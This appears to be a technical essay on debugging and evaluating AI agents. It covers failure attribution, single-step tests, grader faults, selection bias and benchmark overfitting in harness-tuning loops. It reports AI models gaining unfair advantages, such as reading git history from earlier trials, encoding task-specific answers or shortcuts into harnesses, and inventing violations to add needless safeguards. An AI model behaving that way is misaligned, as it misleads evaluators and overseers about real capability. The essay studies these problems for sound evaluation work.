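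The extra rounds lowered accuracy on the short Who&When runs, where the judge had already read nearly everything. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 43.7%. More rounds are worth running only when the judge hasn't yet read part of the record.

### From failed runs to a tested change

A judge that finds the exact step about half the time can suggest where to look, but the developer still has to read the failed runs. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, such as those in the bug tracker and support queue. For each failed run, the developer can note the first wrong step and what went wrong there, then group similar notes.

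Published failure taxonomies are useful as a checklist. MAST, one of the best known, covers systems of several agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises its 14 failure modes under three headings: specification issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. For single agents, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 120 trajectories that found incoherent reasoning, failure to use tool feedback, and loops of repeated actions.

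These categories are usually too broad to suggest a repair. A misread refund policy and a film missing from a top ten are both reasoning errors, but they need different changes. With a narrower label, such as "includes the eleventh row in a top ten", the developer knows what to test. Models are also much worse at naming the type of error than at finding where it occurred. On one set of *Who&When Pro* runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time but named the right error type only 41.0% of the time.

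Once a group of failures is large or serious enough to fix, the developer can write a single-step test that reproduces one of them. For the film run, the test would give the agent everything through step 15 and let it produce step 16. The test would pass if the agent's top ten included *Demon Slayer* and left out *Wonder Woman 1984*.

The developer should first run the test more than once on the unchanged agent. If that agent always passes, the test hasn't reproduced the fault. If it fails 12 of 20 attempts and the changed agent fails one of 20, the change has very probably helped at this step.

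The test also has to accept other sensible actions. For example, the agent might reopen the table before comparing the rankings, and a test that accepts only an immediate comparison would wrongly fail it. Single-step tests are easiest to write for points where few next actions are acceptable.

Each test of something the agent should do needs a matching test where it should not do it. When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, developers can end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a test that the refund agent checks eligibility before paying should be paired with one where the customer only asks about opening hours.

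After the single-step test passes, the developer should rerun the whole task several times and then run the regression suite. The reproduced failures are now part of the development set, so better results on them may only reflect overfitting.

There is some evidence that better diagnoses lead to better agents. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on test tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone.

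### What a single-step test misses

How much a better decision helps the whole task depends on what happens afterwards, including whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Let a be the chance that the agent gets the step right, s the chance that the run then succeeds, and r the chance that the run succeeds even though the agent got the step wrong. The chance of success is

a × s + (1 − a) × r

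Suppose a change raises a from 0.6 to 0.9, while s is 0.8 and r is 0.5. The single-step test score rises by 30 points, but the success rate on the whole task rises by only 9, from 68% to 77%. Preventing mistakes helps less because the agent was already recovering from half of them. The change might also affect s or r. For example, an instruction to copy out every table before comparing it could prevent the film error but leave the agent too little room for later steps.

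A developer can test the start of a recovery by putting an error in the fixed history. For example, if a refund call has just failed, the agent should next retry it or tell the customer, not confirm the refund. But the agent often needs several steps to notice the error, correct it and undo its effects, and only a longer run can test all of them.

The fixed history in a single-step test also comes from the old agent. After the agent's prompts or tools change, it may reach the same decision point with different information or never reach it, so the test can keep passing even though the situation it covers no longer occurs.

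### When the grader or the harness is at fault

Before changing an agent, a developer should check that the agent caused the failure. Raj and colleagues assign each fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. Judges tend to overlook faults in the environment and the grader. In a set of 50 failed runs, Claude Opus 4.8 at first identified 5% of the benchmark's faults. After one more round of searching, it identified 50%, with no false alarms. A benchmark-auditing tool found 83%, but only about half of its reports were right.

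Apparent failures can often have causes other than the model, as the correction of Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score from 42% to 95% shows. Besides the grader that rejected rounded numbers, an Anthropic researcher found ambiguous task descriptions and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. Fixing these faults and switching to a less restrictive harness removed about nine in ten of the original failures without changing the model.

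Anthropic reports only the combined effect of the repairs and the new harness. A team in the same position can separate the two effects by regrading the stored runs with the corrected grader before rerunning the agent in the new harness. Any change in score after the first step comes from the grading alone.

Anthropic also describes tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Claude and other models that followed the instructions lost credit and did worse than models that ignored them. A developer who read only the scores would have concluded that Claude was worse at these tasks. Reading the failed runs together with the grader's code would expose the mismatch.

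Evaluators need to read successful runs too. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history from earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents this.

A defect in the harness can also look like a difference between models. Suppose an agent's database query tool crashes whenever a result has more than 1,000 rows. An older model often starts by requesting a whole table. A newer model usually adds "LIMIT 20", an SQL instruction to return at most 20 rows, and so avoids the crash.

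| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 questions about small tables | 60 right | 60 right |
| 20 questions about large tables | 0 right | 15 right |
| Score with the defect | 60% | 75% |
| Score if the repaired tool lets the older model answer 15 of the 20 | 75% | 75% |

The newer model does score 15 points higher in the original harness, and limiting exploratory queries is a good habit, but the lead doesn't show that the newer model understands the questions better or writes more accurate queries. A team that saw only the scores might pay for the newer model. If they read the older model's failures, they would find the same crash 20 times and repair the tool instead.

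## Terminal-Bench: tuning an agent on the tests it failed

After fixing a fault such as the crashing query tool, a developer usually runs the tests again, reads the failures, changes the harness and reruns the tests. Most agents improve through this development loop, and a model can now run it without a person. The score on the tests usually rises, but the agent may not get better at anything else.

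Much of the evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling a program or recovering data from a damaged database. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has an instruction, an isolated environment with the files and software it needs, a reference solution, and tests that check the result. In September 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* listed GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness at 87.4%.

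These tests had faults too. In May, the benchmark's developers announced version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, and others set limits too tight for a valid solution to finish. In one, the instructions asked for a database query in PostgreSQL while the tests expected Spark SQL. An agent tuned until it passed that task would have learned to ignore the user's instructions. The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, although *Benchmarks as Software* found that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed.

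Even with sound tests, a score can rise without real improvement for three reasons: chance, selection and special-casing.

### Failures that pass on a rerun

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. In one run, about 30 tasks fail. The developer reads those failures, edits the prompt and reruns only the 30. If the edit has no effect, each task still has a 70% chance of passing, so about 21 of them pass. The total rises from about 70 to about 91 out of 100, and the developer appears to have fixed about 21 faults.

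The earlier passes also depended on chance. If the developer reran those 70 tasks, about 21 would fail, and the total would be back at 70. Results picked for being bad tend to improve on the next measurement because they were partly due to bad luck, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

The size of the effect depends on how much each task's result varies. If task i has a chance pᵢ of passing, the expected number of tasks that fail the first run and pass the second is

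Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If each of 100 tasks has a 70% chance of passing, an average of 30 fail, and 21 of those would pass on a rerun. If instead 60 tasks always pass, 20 always fail and 20 pass half the time, the average score is still 70%, but only about 5 of the 30 failures would pass on a rerun. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the score alone, but can by rerunning the failures with the unchanged agent. The edit deserves credit only for passes beyond the number in that rerun.

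### The best of 20 equal versions

A loop that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring version adds a second bias. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a harness on 50 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

Each score is therefore roughly 0.60 + 0.069 × Z, where Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best version is the one with the largest of 20 such draws. If Φ(z) is the chance that one draw is below z, the chance that all 20 are below z is Φ(z)²⁰ when the draws are independent. The largest draw under this distribution averages 1.87, so the expected score of the best version is

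0.60 + 1.87 × 0.069 = 0.73

The developer sees a 13-point gain even though the agent has not improved. Trying fewer versions or using more tasks reduces this bias. The best of four versions would score about 67%, and the best of 20 would score about 64% with 500 tasks.

In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because all versions are tested on the same tasks and share most of their code. An error that all 20 versions share moves their scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. If half of the variance is shared, the best version scores about 69% on average instead of 73%.

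*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this bias in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for answering questions. When the instructions were selected using 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on unseen ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The tasks needed only a single answer, and Hu and Tang expect the bias to be larger for agents, whose results vary more from trial to trial.

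*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bias in tuning a travel-planning agent. Three versions that the loop kept scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 at first, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the team measured them again. Selection on noisy scores can also hide real improvements. In an earlier run, one lucky score was so high that the loop rejected the next eight changes for failing to beat it. The team now remeasures the harness after every accepted change and compares the next candidates with the new score.

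Reporting the peak score of a run makes the problem worse. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a loop on 55 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the score rose from 45.5% to 63.6% in three rounds, a gain of about 18 points, then fell to 50.9% two rounds later, which reduced the gain to about 5 points.

### Changes that contain the answer

The third reason is special-casing, where a change encodes the answer to one task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of edits that models made to the harness after reading failed runs. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens in a dataset. The agent failed it because it joined two text fields before counting. The model added a rule to count the fields separately, along with facts about that dataset's configuration and columns. The agent then passed, but those facts are useless for any other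 dataset.

A single edit can mix general and task-specific advice. After the agent ruined a damaged database by opening it, the model added an instruction to copy the files first, which would help with many databases. It also told the agent to verify all 11 records, a number that applies only to this task. Rerunning the task can't distinguish the general advice from the task-specific advice, because the agent passes with both in place.

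Some edits address failures that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave models records of an agent that had broken no rules, so the right response was to change nothing. Under some conditions, such as when the instruction assumed there had been failures, models still invented violations and added safeguards against them. A developer who asks a model to improve a harness should therefore let it answer that nothing needs fixing.

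Other edits never run. One edit in Tian and colleagues' loop switched on a self-check whose prompt file did not exist, so the edit had no effect on the agent. The loop kept it because the score did not drop. The team now requires evidence that the new code ran at least once before judging an edit.

### Tuning compared with trying again

Wang and colleagues had three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) run the development loop on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used AHE, a method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). That paper used the same 89 tasks from the benchmark's previous version both to tune a harness and to score it.

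The starting harness has a single tool, the command line. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts every task once. The model then reads the trajectories, works out why each attempt passed or failed, and rewrites the prompt, tools, memory or control code. When tests are available, the model also sees their results, and the highest-scoring version becomes the final harness.

This process uses five attempts per task, so Wang and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling, a simpler way to use five attempts. The agent attempts each task five times with the original harness, and one attempt is chosen as the answer using tests, if they are available. Otherwise, the model picks the attempt it considers best. The table shows averages over the three models and two runs.

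| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Repeated sampling, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Tuned harness | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |

With tests, tuning raised pass@1 (the success rate of a single attempt) from 67.6% to 69.7%, while repeated sampling reached 82.0%. The 82.0% is a pass@5 rather than a pass@1, because repeated sampling used the tests to choose among five attempts and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

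Users also can't expect this score, because they normally have no finished tests for a new task and so can't tell which of the five attempts is right. When the model had to choose without tests, repeated sampling scored 72.3%, about 4 points above a single attempt, at roughly five times the cost.

A fairer comparison with tests is between the two pass@5 figures. Five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for the tuning process, so changing the harness did no better than repeating attempts without changes. The result was similar for ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, at 88.7% for the original harness and 86.5% for tuning.

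The 2.1-point gain in pass@1 could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues measured the original harness separately for each half of the experiment, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one and 56.9% in the other even though nothing had changed.

Without tests, tuning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. The model had to judge its own attempts, and it changed the harness based on those judgments. This is a reason to have a reliable grader before automating the loop.

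### Thirty-four tasks outside the loop

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into three groups. The loop used 45 training tasks to find improvements and 10 validation tasks to choose the final version. They held out the other 34 until the end.

| Model | Original harness, held-out tasks | Tuned harness, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
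| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting to the training tasks. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Tuning had raised pass@1 by only about 2 points even on those tasks, so there was little gain to lose.

The sample is also small. If every attempt had a 63% chance of success, the average change would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. The real standard error is probably lower, since some tasks pass or fail every time, but the experiment can't rule out an improvement of a few points. Choosing the final version on 10 validation tasks adds more noise, because each task is worth 10 points.

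The result also covers only one tuning method, and Wang and colleagues switched off its search for ready-made harnesses elsewhere. They suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little room for a better harness to help, since a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. But *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving the same OpenAI model from Codex to the benchmark's own reference harness lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. More time per task closed that gap, so a harness that wastes time can lower scores a great deal on this benchmark.

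In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which overfitting is easier to see. They divided Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 development tasks and 53 held-out tasks, and gave Claude Code up to 48 hours to improve the harness. The score rose from 58.3% to 75.0% on the development tasks, a gain of six tasks, and from 69.8% to 71.7% on the held-out tasks, a gain of one task.

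Their own system, Arbor, gained five tasks in development and four on the held-out set. But Arbor keeps a change only if it raises the score on those same 53 held-out tasks, which inflates its held-out score for the same reason as in the example of the 20 equal versions.

### Gains that carried over

Other studies found that tuning can improve performance on unseen tasks. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tuned a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. With GPT-5.4, the score on the tuning tasks rose from 54.0% to 66.0% in five rounds, and the held-out score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%. AHE, tuned on the same 50 tasks for 20 rounds, reached 63.0% on those tasks and 54.7% on the held-out tasks.

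About three quarters of HarnessCompass's gain carried over to the held-out tasks, compared with a third of AHE's. The held-out gains have a standard error of about 3.3 points, under the cautious assumption that scores before and after tuning are independent. HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but AHE's 3.1-point gain could be.

HarnessCompass is designed to prevent special-casing. Its instructions forbid the model that edits the harness from naming a task, a test or a private function of the program under repair, and from writing code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. Each rule must state when it applies, in terms an agent can check on an unseen task. Before writing anything, the model must assess whether the change would still help with an unfamiliar software library.

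The method has two other parts. In one, the agent reports what it found difficult about using the harness, and the system discards complaints that the trajectory does not support. In the other, the system develops changes to the code and to the written guidance separately, then merges the useful ones. Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time.

| Version | Score on 50 tuning tasks | Score on 450 held-out tasks |
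|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the ban on special-casing | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's reports as well | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| With separate development and merging as well | 66.0% | 60.4% |

When they added the agent's reports, the tuning score rose by 4 points while the held-out score fell by 2.6. A developer who saw only the tuning score would have called this an improvement. The last two versions have the same tuning score, so only the held-out tasks distinguish them.

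The tuned harness also helped a different model, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2% to 73.6% without further tuning. But the held-out tasks come from the same 12 projects as the tuning tasks, so these results don't show how well the harness would work on unfamiliar code.

Tian and colleagues also obtained clear gains on held-out tasks. They tuned harnesses for two Qwen models on 48 travel-planning tasks and tested them on 72 others, then repeated the process with the larger model on a set of web tasks. The table compares their gains with those of the other studies, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

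| Harness and benchmark | Tuning tasks | Gain | Held-out tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's changes, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Jin and colleagues) | 36 | 16.7 | 53 | 1.9 |
| AHE, SWE-bench Verified (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 | 9.0 | 450 | 3.1 |
| HarnessCompass, SWE-bench Verified (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 | 12.0 | 450 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, travel planning (Tian and colleagues) | 48 | 14.3 | 72 | 13.3 |
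| Qwen3.5-9B, travel planning (Tian and colleagues) | 48 | 5.6 | 72 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, web tasks (Tian and colleagues) | 48 | 10.4 | 117 | 8.8 |

The travel-planning runs suggest why some gains carry over. With the original harness, the smaller model often repeated the same call or ran out of steps, and it delivered a plan for only 55% of the held-out tasks. Tuning raised this to 90%. An agent can loop on any task, so a harness that prevents loops helps with tasks nobody has looked at. The plans hardly improved on tasks where the agent had already delivered one. Three other models, whose plans were poor to begin with, showed no measurable gain.

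On the web tasks, most of the gain came from one edit that let the agent see its two most recent pages instead of one, a change that is also useful on almost any website.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evo-Bench*. They asked nine models to improve a minimal harness using 160 visible tasks, then scored the results on 448 held-out ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a harness built by people. The gain was much larger on search tasks, where scores rose from 11.7 to 44.5, than on office tasks, where they rose from 38.4 to 41.6. The original harness offered little more than a command line, so adding ways to browse the web could help with nearly every search task. Huang and colleagues also selected tasks that respond to changes in the harness, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller.

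Gains carry over less well to different kinds of task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested a harness that a model had tuned on three tasks about optimising computer systems. The tuned harness helped most on those three tasks and somewhat on similar ones, but gave no clear gain on unrelated ones.

*Raven* (2026) reports that the HarnessBank method improved a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on held-out tasks from seven benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2. The flat result from Wang and colleagues therefore doesn't show that tuning on this benchmark never generalises, but it does show that a higher score on the tuning tasks isn't enough to establish that the tuning has generalised.

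### Games, where the agent can keep adapting

Wang and colleagues found that changing the harness clearly beat repeated attempts on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. They tested two agents on the 25 public games, allowing each up to 2,000 actions per game. One agent had a fixed harness, and the other could write new tools, notes and instructions for itself during the game. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

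Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 when it could change the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were smaller on five longer games and simulations from the EdgeBench benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's rose from 45.9 to 49.8.

In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. It completed only one of six levels, in 1,415 actions, when all it could do was keep notes. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

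The agent deliberately tailors these changes to the one game it is playing. That is legitimate because the feedback is part of the task. A player can see whether a level is complete, whereas a Terminal-Bench agent in ordinary use can't see hidden tests. The results therefore support letting an agent adapt during a long task with frequent feedback, but they don't show that a harness tuned on one game would help with another.

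### Repairing failures without improving elsewhere

A self-evolving agent writes lessons from its own runs into its memory, instructions or harness. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (October 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such agents can learn from failure alone. They used ten models and three existing systems on tasks that included household chores in a text simulation, customer service and online shopping.

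Each model worked through tasks that it had already failed three times. It started with no lessons and could learn only from further failures, without seeing the grader's verdict or a correct answer. After each update, the researchers let the agent retry the tasks it had just failed. They also tested it at intervals on a fixed set of unseen tasks.

The agents solved some of the failed tasks on the retry, but their scores on unseen tasks rose little and sometimes fell. Extending the household series to 800 tasks did not change this. Some of the successful retries were probably luck. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row (0.8⁴), and it still has a 20% chance of solving it on the next attempt.

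When the researchers read a sample of the updates, they found that 25% to 53% identified the wrong cause, depending on the model, the system and the type of task. Other updates turned a sound observation into a rule that was too broad. For example, one agent noticed that it had to go back before starting a new search, but recorded that it should always go back from a results page.

The researchers removed every lesson they could not verify and retested five combinations of model, system and task type. The agents repaired slightly more of the failed tasks in all five. But on unseen tasks, four of the five did no better than an agent with no lessons, because the remaining lessons were still tied to the steps and conditions of the tasks they came from.

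Telling the agent the grader's verdict helped a little on unseen tasks. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more, perhaps because a successful run contains a whole procedure that works, while a failed one mainly shows what to avoid. But the successful runs came from different and easier tasks, which may explain some of the benefit.

A developer with tests and a good diagnosis is in a better position than these agents. But even a correct diagnosis of one failure may be of little help on the next task, so the developer should also read some successful runs before adding a general rule to the harness.

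### Separate tests for repairs and for overall quality

Debugging tests show whether a known fault is fixed. Estimating how good the agent is requires a separate set of tasks.

Suppose a refund agent sometimes confirms refunds that failed. The developer collects 12 conversations in which this happened, changes the harness, and verifies with repeated runs that the fault is gone. The 12 conversations then belong in the regression suite. Their pass rate doesn't measure how often the agent handles refunds correctly, because the developer chose only conversations with this fault.

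For that estimate, the developer needs refund requests that nobody read while changing the agent. The developer should run both the original and the final version on them, because the held-out tasks may be easier or harder than the development tasks. In Jin and colleagues' split, the original harness scored 58.3% on the development tasks and 69.8% on the held-out ones, so comparing the tuned development score with the held-out score would have been misleading.

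The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two versions get different results. If they differ on a share q of n tasks, with one attempt each, the standard error of the difference in their scores is approximately

√(q / n)

With q at 20%, 50 tasks give a standard error of 6.3 points, too large to detect most improvements. About 300 tasks reduce it to 2.6 points, enough to measure a gain to within 5 points. Hu and Tang similarly found in their own loops that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unseen questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

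A small company that doesn't have 300 spare tasks can still use 50 to detect a large gain or decline, as long as it reports the margin of error and doesn't treat a 3-point rise as progress.

The held-out set also loses its value if the developer keeps consulting it. Choosing the best of 20 versions by their held-out scores brings back the selection bias, and reading the held-out failures to plan the next change turns those tasks into development tasks. A team that tunes its agent every week should choose between versions using development tasks, check the held-out score only at releases, and regularly replace the held-out requests it has read with new ones.

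## ALFWorld: when held-out tasks do not reveal overfitting

On Terminal-Bench, held-out tasks showed that gains on the tuning tasks might not carry over. Held-out tasks can reveal this only if they lack whatever the tuned agent relies on. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, every game follows the same rules, and most of the tuned harnesses did nearly as well on unseen games as on the games used to tune them.

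*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned ALFRED, a benchmark for simulated household robots, into text games. Each game starts with a description of a room and an instruction. In an example from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the room contains an armchair and a coffee table, and the instruction is "put a pillow in armchair". The agent types commands to move around, open cupboards and pick things up, and reads the result of each one.

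ALFWorld has six types of task: placing an object, placing two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. For each type, a program writes the instructions by inserting object and place names into one of two sentence templates. The games use 120 rooms with varying contents, but the commands work the same way in all of them. Fridges cool things, microwaves heat them, and a failed command returns "Nothing happens".

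This regularity makes the games easy to solve with ordinary code. To train their agent, Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert that splits a heating task into six steps: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object there. They describe writing such an expert as relatively straightforward.

The original benchmark has 134 test games in rooms that don't appear in training. A new room changes the layout but not the rules or the phrasing. Shridhar and colleagues' agent did much worse when the phrasing also changed. In the visual version of the new rooms, its success rate fell from 10% to 3% when people wrote the goals in their own words.

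### Dividing a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find out where a tuning gain comes from by running two extra versions of the agent. One is the original harness with as many model calls, or as much other computation, as the tuned harness uses. The other is the tuned harness with its benchmark-specific parts switched off.

Let A be the original harness's score and B the tuned harness's score. Let A⁺ be the original's score with the extra computation, and B⁻ the tuned harness's score without the benchmark-specific parts. Then

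overfitting = B − B⁻

extra computation = A⁺ − A

remainder = B⁻ − A⁺

The three parts add up to the whole gain, B − A. A model finds the benchmark-specific parts of the harness by reading its code and prompts, then proposes the smallest edit that would disable each one. A person checks these edits and the choice of extra computation.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model with a revised harness solved 13 more of the 48 tuning tasks from SWE-bench Verified than it did with the original harness, a gain of 27.1 points. The revised harness warned the agent whenever a patch added 12 lines or deleted 8, because successful fixes in the tuning set were usually short. With this warning switched off, the agent solved 3 fewer tasks. The original harness solved 3 more tasks when given the same amount of computation as the revised one. The other 7 tasks in the gain came from changes that would help in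 any project, such as telling the agent when an edit had not altered the file.

The reviewers may miss some benchmark-specific parts, so the first figure is a minimum and the remainder is a maximum. The entire gain of two other SWE-bench harnesses fell in the remainder, yet both did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks.

### A harness that never calls the model

Ding and colleagues used 50 ALFWorld games for tuning, which covered only three of the six task types and included no bedrooms. Of the 120 held-out games, 95 had a task type or room type missing from the tuning games.

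They tried two tuning methods. In Meta-Harness, a model rewrites the harness's code, and in SkillOpt it edits only a document of written instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 made the changes in both, while smaller Qwen models played the games.

| Method and model playing the games | Gain on tuning games | Share due to overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 points | 100% |
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3.5-2B | 100 points | 100% |
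| Meta-Harness, Qwen3.5-4B | 60 points | 93% |
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3-8B | 64 points | 100% |
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38 points | 95% |
| SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-4B | 46 points | 44% |

On average, overfitting accounted for 89% of the gain, yet the held-out gains were generally large and close to the tuning gains. The exception was the largest model, whose tuned harness did worse than the original on the held-out games.

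The smallest model's score on the tuning games rose from zero to 100% because its new harness no longer called the model. Opus had written a 503-line program that chose every action. The program extracted the object and destination from the instruction, looked up the object's usual locations in a table covering 47 kinds of object, and followed a fixed recipe for cleaning, heating or cooling. It also won 93.3% of the held-out games. That score measures Opus's program, so it gives a buyer no evidence about the Qwen model.

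For the larger models, the harnesses contained similar knowledge in prompts, templates and rules. SkillOpt's document listed the same recipes in plain English, along with a search rule drawn from one lost game involving a lettuce.

The program had a recipe for cooling although none of the tuning games involved cooling. Ding and colleagues suspect that Opus already knew the benchmark, which has been public since 2020. The recipe could also have come from general knowledge, since real fridges also cool food.

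Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what the program is claimed to do. It is an excellent, cheap and fast way to win ALFWorld games, but it is of little use as an agent for following household instructions. It searches the instruction for words such as "cool" and "heat", and a person might write "chill the tomato" instead. Ding and colleagues did not test such instructions, but the program would probably fail many of them.

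LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics, has a more obvious flaw. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option says that another is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and the option saying this was the right answer all 21 times. Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all produced harnesses that favoured such options.

The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is always the correct answer there too. With one tuned harness, the smallest Qwen model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall held-out score of 60% does not show this difference. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut can score the tasks that contain it separately from those that don't, without any new runs.

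Across the four benchmarks, 21 of the 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark had a statistically significant gain on the tuning tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of that gain and extra computation for 14%. These shares depend partly on what the reviewers consider specific to a benchmark, and another team might classify the fridge rule differently.

### Matching the held-out set to the claim

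Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the tuning set. They distinguish four levels of generality and surveyed 33 agent benchmarks to see how many had a suitable held-out set or planned one.

| What the agent is supposed to handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that complied |
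|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem, such as school mathematics | new samples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights | shifted samples, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in a domain, such as using the web | new tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | new domains | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 complied, and 17 had neither a held-out set nor plans for one. An earlier version of the survey, in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), found that 5 of 17 benchmarks complied. These counts are now out of date. For example, τ-bench had no held-out set at the time of the survey, but later versions added telecom and banking tasks.

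Kapoor and colleagues report that STeP, then the top agent on WebArena at 35.8%, used a rule to find user profiles on the benchmark's copy of Reddit. It added "/user/" and the person's username to the web address instead of navigating to the profile, which would fail if the site changed its address format. STeP's developers wanted an agent for tasks known in advance, so the rule suited their purpose, but someone choosing an agent for other websites would learn little from STeP's score.

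Kapoor and colleagues' survey also covers ALFWorld, which they classify as a benchmark for any household task. They object that its held-out games have new rooms but the same six task types, and they recommend holding out some of the types. Ding and colleagues did this, and the program without a model still won nearly all the held-out games. Withholding task types does little to reveal overfitting when all six use the same commands, objects and sentence patterns, and when the model that writes the harness may have known them beforehand.

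### Changing the benchmark and keeping the tasks

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work only on particular tasks from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. A rule that opens a known document when it recognises a certain question is useless on a new question, but a rule that searches one folder first, because the benchmark usually keeps the evidence there, also works on held-out questions.

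To expose the second kind, Zhu and colleagues change how the benchmark presents its tasks, for example by reordering files or reformatting search results. The questions, answers, evidence and scoring stay the same. Since a new format might make the tasks harder for any agent, they compare gains over the original harness:

loss of gain = gain on the published version − gain on the altered version

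If the original and tuned harnesses both drop by 10 points, the loss is zero. A large loss means the tuned harness's advantage depended on the old format.

Some such dependence is acceptable, because a harness has to adapt to its documents and tools. OfficeQA, one of the benchmarks they tested, asks questions about US Treasury documents. An instruction to keep track of units, such as thousands or millions of dollars, helps with any version of those documents. A rule that always takes the unit from the line above a table would depend on the layout of this collection, where a table follows 95.2% of the unit statements. Relying on a format is still reasonable if the real system guarantees it.

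Their method, CHASE, uses one model to improve the harness and another to look for a format change that removes the improvement. Later versions of the harness must keep most of their gain under every confirmed change. The table compares CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a tuning method without this requirement.

| Benchmark and harness | Gain, published version | Gain, altered version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve | 8.6 points | 3.8 points |
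| SWE-Bench Pro, CHASE | 11.4 points | 10.5 points |
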